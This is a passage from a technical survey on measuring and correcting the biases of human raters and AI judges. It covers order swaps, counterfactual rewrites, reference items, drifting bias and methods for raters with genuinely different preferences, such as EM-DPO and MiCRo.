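| HelpSteer3 | 49.0% | 55.6% | 59.2% | 57.2% |
| CivilComments | 70.2% | 71.6% | 74.7% | 73.1% |
| MT-Bench | 60.0% | 60.0% | 59.4% | 58.1% |

ISP beat majority voting on three of the six datasets, tied on two and did slightly worse on one. It had a slightly higher error than majority voting on all six sets of numerical scores, but that test is less fair because ISP is designed for choices between fixed answers. Both versions of CARE beat majority voting on four of the datasets in the table and lost to it on LIAR2 and MT-Bench.

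## Reference checks, controlled changes and drifting bias

Ratings alone are usually not enough to identify the bias that all raters share. To recover it, an analyst needs measurements in which the bias and the true value behave differently. Sensors that measure one another are a simple example.

### Sensors that measure each other

Shi, De Persis and colleagues (2020), in *Bias Estimation in Sensor Networks*, study networks in which each sensor measures the difference between its neighbours' values and its own. Let x_i be the true value at sensor i, such as its position along a road, and let w_i be its constant bias. Its reading of neighbour j is

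z_ij = x_j − x_i + w_i

Sensor j measures the same gap from the other end, so the true difference changes sign while the bias does not. Adding the two readings gives

z_ij + z_ji = w_i + w_j

If two sensors 10 metres apart measure each other's relative position as +12 and −7, their biases add up to 5. An analyst can find this sum by adding the readings, without knowing the distance.

One sum isn't enough to find two biases, but three sensors that all measure one another supply three sums for three unknowns. Writing s_12 for the sum from sensors 1 and 2, and so on,

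w_1 = (s_12 + s_13 − s_23)/2

With sums of 5, 1 and 2, the first sensor's bias is 2, and subtraction gives 3 and −1 for the others.

The readings from four sensors in a ring don't determine their biases. Adding any number to the biases of sensors 1 and 3, and subtracting it from those of sensors 2 and 4, leaves all four sums of neighbouring biases unchanged. This is possible in any bipartite network, meaning one whose sensors fall into two groups with measurements only between the groups. A ring with an odd number of sensors can't be divided this way, because two neighbours would end up in the same group. Shi and colleagues prove that the readings of a connected network determine every bias if and only if the network is not bipartite. A single odd ring is enough, because its readings determine the biases of its own sensors, which give the biases of their neighbours, and so on through the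 network. The result holds even if all the sensors have the same bias.

In a bipartite network, the analyst has to assume something about the biases. If fewer than half of the sensors are biased, the correct solution is the one with the fewest biased sensors, because any other solution would make all the accurate sensors look biased. Two accurate sensors are enough if the biases of the others all differ in size. Neither assumption would help much with AI judges, because the worry there is that most of the panel has a similar bias.

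Shi and colleagues leave out random error. If each reading has an error variance of σ², the three-sensor formula's estimate has a variance of 1.5σ², so in practice an analyst would average repeated readings.

### Judging a pair in both orders

A single judge can supply both readings by comparing the same two responses twice, in opposite orders. Let d be the log-odds with which the judge would prefer A to B if order had no effect, and let β be the extra log-odds for whichever response comes first. The log-odds of choosing the first response are

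A first: d + β
B first: −d + β

Half the sum of the log-odds for the two orders is β, and half the difference is d. If the judge chooses the first response 88% of the time when A comes first and 50% of the time when B does, the log-odds are about 2 and 0, so d and β are both about 1. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for a model that allows ties. With only one order, we can estimate d + β but not d or β separately.

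AI judges often return a verdict without a probability, but the verdicts from many pairs are enough. If the random errors in the two verdicts are independent, then for any pair

P(first response both times) / P(second response both times) = exp(d + β) × exp(−d + β) = exp(2β)

The quality gap cancels. Suppose a judge sees 1,000 pairs in both orders. In 150 pairs it chooses whichever response comes first both times, and in 50 it chooses whichever comes second both times. Then β is half of log 3, or 0.55, and the judge would choose the first of two equally good responses 63% of the time.

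*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends accepting a verdict only if it is the same in both orders, and otherwise recording a tie. This stops position from deciding the winner, but a strongly biased judge will produce many false ties. With β = 2 and d = 1, the judge picks the first response both times in 70% of trials, so these are recorded as ties even though A is clearly better.

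Those inconsistent verdicts can contain useful information. In *Tampered ML* (2026), language models chose between an original machine-learning study design and a version with a planted flaw. Some chose correctly in only one order. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the most visible position biases, but when it chose correctly in only one order, its explanation in that order identified the flaw in 92% of cases, as graded by another model.

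Position bias varies widely between judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges with the responses in both orders and measured how far each judge's rate of choosing the first response was from 50%. The distance was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Small samples can easily miss such differences. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the first answer won 17 of 29 questions with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, which is consistent with chance but also with a substantial bias.

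A single β per judge is a simplification. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias depends on the task and is strongest when two responses are close in quality. A constant β already predicts some of the effect of closeness in quality. With β = 0.5, reversing the order changes A's chance of winning by 24 percentage points if the responses are equally good, but by only 2 points if d is 4.

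Zhang and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 simulated comparisons with one unbiased AI judge and one that favoured the first position. With both orders, the method estimated β at 0.01 for the unbiased judge and 1.40 for the other. With only one order, its estimates stayed clearly wrong. The method assumes that each rater's behaviour stays constant and models only position bias for AI judges.

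Swapping the order also doesn't show which raters to trust. On real ratings of news summaries, adding GPT-4o-mini's verdicts raised the method's accuracy in predicting experts' labels from 44% to 65%, but lowered its accuracy in predicting crowd workers' labels from 69% to 42%.

### Rewriting a response to change one feature

Order swaps work because a response is equally good in either position. Length has no such natural reversal, so the analyst has to create the comparison by rewriting a response to be longer or shorter without making it better or worse. VoirDire, the method of Shin and Sala, does this for panels of AI judges. It has four steps:

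1. Make pairs of inputs that differ in a surface feature, such as formatting, length or the order of two candidates. Some changes follow a fixed rule, and a language model makes the others. A program checks that the rewrites keep required content, such as numbers.
2. Have the same judges score both versions, and record the changes in their scores as a vector Δ. If quality stayed the same, Δ contains only the effect of the surface feature and random error.
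3. Average ΔΔᵀ over all the pairs to get a matrix G. Its main eigenvectors are the patterns in which the judges' scores move together when the surface changes.
4. Reduce those patterns in the original scores x by calculating x − αGx/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of G and α is between 0 and 1. Then choose weights for the judges that make the combined score vary a lot between items but little between two versions of the same item.

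A controlled change can show which account is right in the earlier example of four judges, where several accounts fitted the scores equally well. If a longer rewrite raises the scores of judges 1 and 2 by half a point and lowers those of judges 3 and 4 by half a point, wordiness must affect all four, and averaging their scores cancels the effect. If only the scores of judges 3 and 4 change, the analyst should rely on judges 1 and 2.

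The pairs can also identify individual biased judges. A judge's average score change measures its bias towards the feature, including any part that the whole panel shares. With 32 pairs and a standard deviation of 1 point in the changes, the standard error is 0.18 points. Shin and Sala found that judges whose scores typically changed by larger amounts tended to agree less with the correct answers, although the strength of this relationship varied between datasets.

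However, weighting the judges' scores differently can't remove every shared bias. If every judge gives wordiness half as much weight as quality, as in an earlier example, every weighted average of their scores contains the two in the same proportion, so removing wordiness would also remove quality. If the analyst knows how wordy each response is, they could instead measure the effect of wordiness from the rewrites and subtract it from each score.

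### How VoirDire performed

Shin and Sala tested VoirDire on 12 datasets, using panels of 11 judges for numerical scores and 20 for two-way judgments. All the judges were open-weight models with at most 14 billion parameters. The other methods tested include majority voting, averaging and CARE, and the table compares VoirDire with the most accurate of them on each dataset. Lower average error and higher accuracy are better.

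| Dataset | Measure | Best other method | VoirDire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Error | 0.694 | 0.508 |
| SummEval | Error | 0.729 | 0.701 |
| OpenAI summaries | Error | 1.392 | 1.346 |
| HelpSteer2 | Error | 0.981 | 0.951 |
| ASSET | Error | 27.63 | 26.93 |
| Review-5K | Error | 1.957 | 1.862 |
| Chatbot Arena | Accuracy | 59.6% | 64.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | Accuracy | 60.5% | 65.8% |
| LIAR2 | Accuracy | 67.8% | 68.6% |
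| HelpSteer3 | Accuracy | 59.2% | 61.0% |
| CivilComments | Accuracy | 74.7% | 73.9% |
| MT-Bench | Accuracy | 61.3% | 62.4% |

VoirDire did best on every dataset except CivilComments, where CARE still did better. VoirDire reduced error on the scoring tasks by an average of 7.4%, but most of that came from Yelp. Without Yelp, the average reduction was about 3.5%.

The method needs labels for tuning, though not for making or scoring the rewrites. Shin and Sala set aside 10% of the items in the scoring datasets and 15% in the others. They used the correct answers for these items to choose α, another setting and the kinds of rewrite. They started with 12 to 53 candidate kinds per dataset and kept two to six. On three datasets, including CivilComments, the best α was zero, so VoirDire only reweighted the judges there.

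This tuning may make the results look slightly better than they are. Shin and Sala chose one configuration per dataset by its average performance over five random validation sets, and an item used for validation in one split was presumably a test item in others. The main comparison also leaves out methods that use the validation labels to correct the judges directly. The Yelp validation set contained about 500 labels, enough to estimate each judge's average error quite precisely.

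A separate test measured how much surface changes to an answer moved the combined score. On a scale of 1 to 10, adding rich formatting shifted a simple average of the judges by 0.51 points, CARE's score by 0.42 and VoirDire's by 0.30. VoirDire kept 72 to 81% of its benefit when it learned from kinds of formatting other than the one tested, which is useful because an analyst will rarely think of every variation in advance.

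### Rewrites that change more than they should

A language model that rewrites a text may also fix its typos, and a judge's score may rise for that reason alone. *RATE* (2024) deals with this by rewriting twice. One of its examples tests whether starting a response with a vowel affects a reward model's score. A response that started with a vowel and contained typos scored −7.6. A rewrite that started with a consonant scored −5.6, which suggests a penalty of 2 for vowels. But when the language model rewrote that version to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, so the whole difference came from fixing the typos.

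Double rewriting can't show whether a change affects quality. Extra formatting may make an answer easier to read, in which case some of the higher score is deserved. The analyst has to judge that the two versions are equally good, and any mistake in that judgement becomes part of the estimated bias.

*Measuring Social Biases of Crowd Workers using Counterfactual Queries* (2020) proposes similar tests for people as an alternative to surveys about prejudice, which make workers aware that someone is evaluating them. Human raters may recognise the second version of an item and repeat their earlier answer, so it helps to separate the versions or give them to different raters from the same pool. An AI judge that scores each version in a fresh session has no access to its earlier answer.

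### Items with known answers

The most direct check is to mix in items whose true values the analyst knows. A rater's estimated bias is then the average difference between their scores and the true values. As in the additive model, the standard error of this estimate is σ/√n, so for a rater with a random error σ of 2 points, 64 reference items give a standard error of 0.25. A bias of half a point would be two standard errors from zero, and the usual 5% test would detect it about half the time. Raising the chance of detection to 80% takes about 125 items.

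Few tests use that many. In a simulation of 31 crowd workers, *Cheaper and Better* (2015) used 10 control questions. For a worker who is right 80% of the time, an accuracy estimate from 10 questions has a standard error of 13 percentage points. All the methods the paper tested for selecting workers improved with more questions.

A latent-state model reduces the number of reference items needed. The ordinary ratings already determine the differences between raters, so the reference items only need to fix the one missing constant. During EM, the analyst holds the quality of each reference item at its known value, so a constant can no longer move from the offsets into the qualities. If ten raters each score the same 25 reference items, the standard error of their average offset is 2/√250, or 0.13 points, compared with 0.4 for one rater.

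This calculation assumes that the answer key is exact. If each reference value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error for the ten raters rises to 0.24, because the same errors in the key affect all ten comparisons. Any persistent bias in the key shifts the estimate by its full amount, however many items are used.

For category labels, the analyst can also choose which items go into the reference set. With 100 harmful and 100 safe items, the standard error of a 40% miss rate is 5 percentage points, compared with 15 in the earlier example, where only ten of the 200 items were harmful. But the reference items must resemble the ordinary ones, because a rater who catches every obvious threat in the reference set may still miss veiled threats elsewhere.

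In preference data, pairs of equally good responses can be used to measure a bias that raters share. If raters choose the longer response in 80 of 100 such pairs, their estimated shared bias towards length is 1.39 log-odds units, with a standard error of 0.25.

### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

Developers often have a small set of human labels and a much larger set of AI labels. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, treat the human labels as correct and use them to limit the harm from the AI labeller's bias. They work with gradients, which give the direction in which a batch of labels pushes the parameters of the model in training. Their method combines three of them:

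a × (human labels) + b × (AI labels on the other items) + (1 − a − b) × (AI labels on the items that also have human labels)

If B is the bias in the average gradient from AI labels, the bias of the combination is (1 − a)B. Earlier methods set a to 1, which removes the bias. But however many AI labels they use, their variance can't fall below S/n, where n is the number of human labels and S is the part of the variance in the human-label gradients that the AI labels can't predict.

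Frankel and colleagues instead accept some bias if it reduces the variance enough. With an unlimited supply of AI labels, the best choice is

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

and the expected squared error is a × S/n. Take S/n = 0.04 and a small bias, B = 0.1. Then a is 0.2 and the expected squared error is 0.008, compared with 0.04 for the unbiased method and 0.01 for using the AI labels alone. If B is 1, a rises to 0.96, and the error of 0.038 is almost the same as for the unbiased method. In practice, the method has to estimate these quantities during training, so it won't do quite this well.

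In most of the experiments, the simulated AI labeller reversed correct labels at random, which tests robustness to random error. A smaller experiment is more relevant to persistent bias because it used real reward models as labellers, which disagreed with people mainly on features such as wordiness and formatting. Another labeller had a randomly initialised output layer. Human labels covered 5% of the data. The table shows how accurately the trained reward model predicted held-out human preferences. PP-SSL is one of the earlier unbiased methods.

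| AI labeller | Agreement with people | Human labels only | All labels pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2 Large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Random output layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Pooling the labels without correction lowered accuracy when the AI labeller was poor. ABC-Align was the most accurate in every row. In the last row, adding a random labeller's labels raised accuracy by 5 points, which is puzzling because those labels should provide almost no information about human preferences. In theory, the method should fall back on the human labels in this case, so some of the improvement may come from another effect, such as steadier training.

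The method also improved direct preference optimisation. With human labels for 5% of the pairs and random errors in 10% of the AI labels, the trained model predicted 72% of held-out preferences, compared with 69% for PP-SSL and 64% for human labels alone. ABC-Align does not identify biased raters within a pool, and any bias in the human labels remains.

### Estimating a bias that drifts

Reference checks go out of date if a rater's bias changes. Hodson and Schwarz (2026), in *Bias corrections and prediction intervals for time-series measurements*, address this problem for environmental sensors, which collect dirt and slowly drift out of calibration. Operators measure the effect of the dirt by comparing readings before and after cleaning, and measure the calibration error by testing the clean sensor against a known standard.

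Between checks, Hodson and Schwarz model the error as a random walk, possibly with a steady trend. Its variance grows by σ² per unit of time. If the checks are exact, the best estimate of the error between two of them is a straight line. The variance around that line at time t, for checks at t₀ and t₁, is

σ²(t − t₀)(t₁ − t)/(t₁ − t₀)

The same formula could apply to a human rater. Suppose the variance of the rater's bias grows by 0.01 per week and exact checks are ten weeks apart. The error in the estimated bias has a standard deviation of 0.16 points halfway between two checks, and 0.32 points ten weeks after the latest check. Waiting for the next check and using both to correct the ratings between them is therefore more accurate than correcting the ratings immediately.

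Real checks contain random error, so Hodson and Schwarz use a Kalman filter and smoother. They track the sensor's own error, whereas the Hebei pollution model used the same tools to track hidden pollution. Suppose a rater's measured bias is 0 at one check and 0.5 ten weeks later, and each check has a standard error of 0.2 (a variance of 0.04). By the later check, the variance of the predicted bias has grown to 0.14. The filter therefore gives the new measurement a weight of 0.14/(0.14 + 0.04), or 0.78, and estimates the bias at 0.39. The smoother then raises the earlier estimate from 0 to 0.11, since part of the apparent change was probably random error.

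If every check uses the same reference standard, the standard's own error affects all of them, and more checks don't average it out. But the error cancels when one check is subtracted from another, so a fixed set of reference items can measure a rater's drift accurately even if some of the reference answers are wrong.

A new sensor has too few checks to show its rate of drift. Hodson and Schwarz therefore average its estimated rate with the typical rate for the network, giving the sensor's own data more weight over time. If the network's average counts as 20 weeks of evidence and a new sensor has 5 weeks of checks, the sensor's own estimate gets a weight of 20%. Newly hired raters could similarly start from the average of the pool.

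Hodson and Schwarz applied the method to water-temperature sensors from the US Geological Survey, using 1,357 sensors to study calibration drift and 2,632 to study errors from dirt. Their 95% intervals for the next check contained 94% of the measured drift errors and 96% of the errors from dirt. But extreme errors were much more common than they would be under a normal distribution, probably because storms and other events cause sudden changes. Hodson and Schwarz suggest a heavier-tailed distribution for such data and fit it by EM, which gives less weight to unusually large jumps.

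Sudden changes are also likely with AI judges, so it is safer to run new reference checks after every change of model version or prompt than to assume slow drift.

### When working conditions shift many raters together

Comparing raters with one another can reveal that one has drifted, but not that all have drifted equally. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that sustained stress, for example from reading distressing material, may lead human raters to favour responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. Raters who work for the same company under similar conditions might then all shift in the same direction.

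They also calculate how such shared conditions could reduce the evidence in a dataset. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much evidence as 48 independent raters. This makes a shared bias harder to estimate, but it doesn't change the average size of the bias.

The proposal is a hypothesis with no results yet. The evidence for psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and nobody has shown that strain changes how raters compare responses. Strain could carry over from safety work to preference labelling, or arise from distressing prompts within the preference work itself. Records of earlier assignments would help test for carry-over. If the prompts have an effect, labels should change within a session when the share of distressing material rises. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that stable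 labels over time, after accounting for topic, model version and changes to the instructions, would count against their hypothesis.

The most direct of their five predictions is that a rater's preference for validating responses should increase with exposure to distressing content. Testing this requires private records from the companies that collect the labels, so the researchers plan to start with the outputs of trained models, using 200 prompts covering trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and ambiguous safety situations. The pilot would compare three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an open model. The pilot can only test whether their measures of emotional style work, because GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for that model and there is no data on human raters' conditions.

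A company could run a stronger test with repeated reference pairs, each contrasting a validating response with a more measured one. It would randomly assign each pair to the start or end of a rater's session. A consistent difference between early and late ratings could not come from the pairs themselves. To separate distress from ordinary fatigue, the company would also need to compare sessions of the same length with more and less distressing material.

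## When raters do not share one true answer

The models described so far assume that every item has one true value and that raters differ only in how they report it. That assumption fails when people want different things. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that one user may prefer a detailed answer that another finds too verbose. A rater can therefore give a low score because they have different needs, rather than because their ratings are unreliable.

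EM still estimates a hidden value, but the estimate only summarizes what this pool of raters prefers. A rater's estimated bias is their distance from that summary, so the same person can look biased in one pool and accurate in another.

Researchers questioned whether labelled data always has one correct answer well before the question reached AI feedback. In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty called the single correct label a myth of human annotation. Barbara Plank defended variation in human labels in 2022, and Aida Davani and colleagues argued in *Dealing with Disagreements* (2022) for looking beyond the majority vote in subjective tasks. More recently, Kraus and Kroll argued in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) that the meaning of disagreement depends on the task. Disagreement about how often a name appears in a document is error because there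 is one answer, but some disagreement about whether language is sexist is information because raters draw on their own experiences and beliefs.

### A minority that prefers detail

Suppose 100 raters each compare 40 pairs of responses. In 20 of the pairs, one response contains a factual error, and every rater chooses the correct response 90% of the time. In the other 20, both responses are correct, but one is brief and the other detailed. Eighty raters choose the brief response 90% of the time, and the other 20 raters choose the detailed one 90% of the time. Brief responses therefore get 74% of the votes on these pairs.

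The table shows how three models fit these votes. Crowd-BT, from the section on pairwise preferences, gives each rater one reliability number. The two-group model gives each group its own rewards.

| Model | Majority: correct | Majority: brief | Minority: correct | Minority: brief | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rates | 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% | – |
| Bradley-Terry | 90% | 74% | 90% | 74% | −1,796 |
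| Crowd-BT | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% | −1,595 |
| Two groups | 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% | −1,350 |

Crowd-BT estimates the minority raters' reliability at 0.5, the same as random guessing, because they side with the majority on 90% of the factual pairs and 10% of the length pairs, which averages to 50%. The model therefore gives no weight to any of their votes, including those that correctly identify factual errors.

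A model with a bias parameter for length avoids this problem on the factual pairs, but it still makes the minority look more biased. The log-odds of choosing the detailed response are −2.2 for the majority and +2.2 for the minority. If the analyst sets the average bias to zero, the majority's bias is −0.9 and the minority's is +3.5. The minority looks four times as biased because it has a quarter as many raters as the majority.

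The two-group model has an advantage because the data include factual pairs. With only the length pairs, Crowd-BT could give the minority a reliability of 0 and predict every rater's choices as well as the two-group model does. It would then be impossible to tell from the votes whether the twenty people in the minority always get the answer backwards or just like detail.

Ordinary DPO would also serve the minority badly, because almost everyone would get brief answers. A 74% vote share corresponds to a reward gap of 1.05, and with β = 0.1 the ideal optimum multiplies the odds of a brief answer by about 35,000.

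A single fit can also fail the raters as a whole. Suppose the 80% majority cares little about length and chooses the brief response only 65% of the time, while the 20% minority chooses the detailed one 98% of the time. Brief responses still win 52% of the votes, but the average log-odds across raters are 0.8 × 0.62 − 0.2 × 3.89 = −0.28, which favours detail. *The Sign Estimator* describes this as giving too much influence to weak preferences and too little to strong ones. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang) points out that standard methods may not satisfy users even on average.

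According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), training one model towards the average reward requires some information about the raters, at least which labels came from the same person. It also requires treating one unit of reward as equally important to everyone. Votes can't show whether it is, because a person may very consistently choose one answer over another without caring much which one they get.

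### Evidence that disagreement has structure

If disagreement were only random error, it would not depend on who the raters are. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PluriHarms* by having 100 people each rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They recorded the raters' backgrounds and values, and chose many borderline prompts.

People with more experience of toxic content online gave higher harm ratings, while more educated, male and liberal raters gave lower ones. But rater traits explained only 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits, such as education together with a prosocial outlook. Features of the prompts explained 27%. Some traits also mattered more for certain prompts. For example, political affiliation changed how strongly a risk to children raised the rating.

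Disagreement in this dataset therefore has some structure, but demographic groups explain little of it. Correcting each group's average would miss most of the differences between individuals. A difference linked to raters' backgrounds also isn't necessarily legitimate, since groups can differ in their prejudices.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people about what they want from chatbots, using nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. Two responses reflected opposite values, such as religious tradition and secular reason, one was balanced, and one was a language model's default answer.

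In every country, many people leaned towards each combination of values. But most of the 21 language models' English answers were secular and favoured self-expression over security, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences. In 60 to 80% of cases, a set of four answers from one model contained no traditional response, or none that emphasised security.

The choice of responses matters for detecting bias because raters can only disagree about the responses they see. If every candidate answer to "I'm struggling with a loss" is secular, religious and secular raters may appear to have the same preferences. Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write four responses with diverse values. Fine-tuning on preferences between these responses taught models any of the four values they tested, with win rates of around 70 to 90%. With ordinary responses, the win rates were close to chance. An AI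 judge supplied the preferences, so the experiment tests the choice of responses rather than how people rate them.

The survey results are also a reason for caution about dividing raters into types. People's scores had a single peak near the balanced position, not separate clusters. A two-group model would fit such data better than a model that assumes one true answer, but with no gap in the scores to separate the groups, the boundary between them would be arbitrary.

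Few datasets allow this kind of analysis. PRISM, a well-known dataset on contested topics, has 27,172 comparisons from 1,500 raters, but only one rater per prompt. Zhang and colleagues therefore released Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. The median rater made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM.

### EM for groups of raters

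EM can identify groups of raters instead of faulty raters. The hidden variable is then each rater's type, and raters of different types have different ideas of a good answer. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) introduces EM-DPO, which trains a separate language model for each type.

The E-step calculates the probability that rater i belongs to type k:

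γ_ik = λ_k Π_j P_k(choice j) / Σ_h λ_h Π_j P_h(choice j)

Here λ_k is the share of raters of type k, and P_k(choice j) is the probability that the language model for type k assigns to the rater's jth choice. The M-step sets λ_k to the average of γ_ik over all raters. It then trains each language model by DPO on all raters' choices, weighting rater i's choices by γ_ik.

In the example with 80 and 20 raters, a rater who chooses the detailed response in four out of five length pairs has a 99.5% chance of belonging to the minority. If a rater has judged only one pair and chose the detailed response, the chance is only 69%, because the minority is small and the majority sometimes chooses the detailed response too.

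Chidambaram and colleagues tested EM-DPO on 1,500 simulated raters whose answers to poll questions matched the frequencies seen in four countries. Each rater answered 32 questions, and the method received no country labels. The table shows how accurately the best of the resulting models predicted each country's choices.

| Country | Share of raters | Ordinary DPO | EM-DPO | DPO with known countries |
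|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 15% | 68.1% | 71.0% | 70.3% |
| Indonesia | 20% | 73.2% | 71.5% | 74.0% |
| Mexico | 30% | 75.4% | 74.7% | 73.8% |
| Pakistan | 35% | 75.4% | 76.7% | 77.9% |

Accuracy rose most for the smallest group, which fits the argument about minorities. But it fell for two of the four countries, and the average gain was only about half a percentage point. EM-DPO did better on the average reward gap between chosen and rejected answers, which rose for all four countries.

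A developer who can't tell which type a new user belongs to still needs a single model. Chidambaram and colleagues combine the separate models into one that minimises the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is the reward it loses by not having its own model. On the poll data, this reduced the largest regret from 3.18 with ordinary DPO to 1.73.

EM-DPO's results depend on the starting groups, which come from a simpler clustering algorithm. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* also criticises the method for its complexity and lack of guarantees. Nor does the method distinguish bias from ordinary differences in taste. If a fifth of raters favoured answers signed with men's names, EM-DPO could give them their own model, just as it would for raters who like detail.

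### Why one choice between two responses is not enough

Finding groups of raters is impossible in some datasets, however many raters they include. Chidambaram and colleagues consider raters who each make one choice between two responses. If half of them have exactly the opposite preferences to the other half, every response wins 50% of the time, just as it would if nobody had any preference.

The problem isn't limited to even splits. Let p be the probability that somebody who prefers brief answers chooses the brief one. If 80% of raters prefer brief answers and 20% prefer detailed ones equally strongly, the brief response's share of the votes is

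0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.6p + 0.4 × 0.5

The right-hand side describes a pool in which 60% prefer brief answers and 40% don't care. The two sides are equal for every p, so varying the difference in length would not help distinguish the pools. A developer might want to offer detailed answers to the first pool but not the second.

Offering three responses can separate the two explanations. Suppose there is also a response of medium length, with a reward halfway between the other two. The shares of the votes would be:

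| Raters | Brief | Medium | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% prefer brief, 20% prefer detailed | 57% | 23% | 20% |
| 60% prefer brief, 40% don't care | 55% | 27% | 18% |

People who have no preference choose the medium response a third of the time, while people with a preference in either direction mostly avoid it. The difference is only four percentage points, so detecting it reliably would take at least about a thousand votes.

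Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that one choice per rater, from at least three options, can determine the whole distribution of preferences in the pool. For this to hold, the reward must be a weighted sum of known features, the responses must vary enough in those features, and what raters see must not depend on their preferences. A technical condition also rules out very extreme preferences. The theorem does not cover the preferences of any particular rater.

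In a test of this idea, each simulated rater had one of three personality types, two of them exact opposites, and made one choice. Offering three options instead of two raised EM-DPO's accuracy for the opposite types from 51.5% and 55.0% to 58.4% for both. Accuracy for the third type fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained with the true types reached 71 to 77%, so even with three options, most of the gap remained.

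An alternative is to collect many two-way choices from each rater. In the example with 80 and 20 raters, even two choices per person would help. A rater would choose the brief response both times in 65% of cases, compared with 59% if 40% of the raters didn't care. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that the number of choices required grows with the number of features in the reward, so a realistic reward model would need many choices from each rater. This approach also requires knowing which rater made each choice.

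### Mixtures without rater identities

MiCRo, from Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, attaches the hidden groups to individual labels instead of raters. It uses K reward functions and lets their weights depend on the prompt:

P(A preferred to B) = Σ_k f_k(prompt) / (1 + exp(−(r_k(A) − r_k(B))))

Shen and colleagues fit the weights f_k and rewards r_k by gradient descent, not EM. They also prove a lower bound on the extra loss from using a single reward function. If every group makes up at least a fraction ρ of the raters, the average loss per vote exceeds the unavoidable part by at least 2ρKV, however much data is collected. Here V is the variance of the groups' choice probabilities. For the length pairs in the example, the bound is 2 × 0.2 × 2 × 0.16 = 0.13, and the actual excess is 0.25.

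In a second stage, MiCRo uses context such as "I want a rigorous answer" to learn which reward function suits a particular user. It multiplies each reward function's weight by exp(−loss/τ), where the loss is the negative log of the probability that the function gave to the user's choice. With τ = 1, this is the same Bayes' rule calculation as in EM-DPO's E-step. MiCRo then trains the part of the model that sets the weights, so that it predicts the updated weights from the prompt and context.

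On a test with nine criteria, including humour and scientific rigour, MiCRo predicted 82% of preferences, compared with 66% for a single reward function. With a much larger training set, its advantage shrank to about one percentage point. On another dataset, MiCRo raised accuracy for helpfulness from 78% to 83% but lowered it for verbosity from 88% to 85%.

Shen and colleagues created the conflicting labels in these tests by mixing ratings on different criteria, so the groups were criteria such as clarity and humour. The tests therefore don't show that MiCRo can find groups of people. MiCRo also has the same identification problem as other methods that use anonymous two-way votes. It can adapt when users say what they want, but it can't distinguish whether an unusual rater was careless, biased or looking for something else.

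### Repeated items

Asking a rater the same question twice shows whether an unusual answer is stable. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what such repeats can determine. Let m be a rater's probability of choosing response A minus their probability of choosing B, and let τ be the variance of m across raters. Then

disagreement between two raters − disagreement of one rater with themselves = τ/2

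In the length example, two randomly chosen raters disagree on 38.5% of pairs, while the same rater gives different answers to a repeated pair 18% of the time. The gap of 20.5 points is the disagreement that comes from persistent differences between raters. If every rater chose the brief response 74% of the time, both figures would be 38.5% and the gap would be zero.

The formula assumes that the two answers are independent apart from the rater's preference. Raters who remember their first answer will repeat it too often, which makes the persistent part look larger than it is.

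A forced choice can also hide raters who consider the responses equally good. Saravanan and colleagues show that anonymous votes can split evenly because everyone chooses at random, because raters are permanently divided into two camps, or because they would all call every pair a tie. Asking the same raters again measures the permanent division, and letting them abstain measures the ties. In their simulations, a procedure needed both kinds of data to choose reliably between averaging the votes, personalising the answers and asking for more information.

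Saravanan and colleagues state that persistent disagreement need not reflect meaningful differences in values. A rater who always favours men's names will pass a test of repeated items as easily as one who always wants more detail, so passing does not show that a rater's preference is legitimate.

### What filtering inconsistent raters does

Real raters can be very inconsistent. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues examined cases in PRISM where the same person had scored an identical exchange more than once. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. In the PluriHarms data, they compared pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. A rater's two scores were within 15 points in 71% of cases but more than 30 points apart in 17%. One rater gave scores of 100 and 0 to two versions of a request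 to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. They grouped the prompts by type of harm, such as self-harm or privacy. To measure consistency, they divided how much each rater's scores varied within a group by how much they would vary in a random set of prompts of the same size. They then repeatedly drew five raters per prompt, labelled the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50, and compared the results for different pools of raters.

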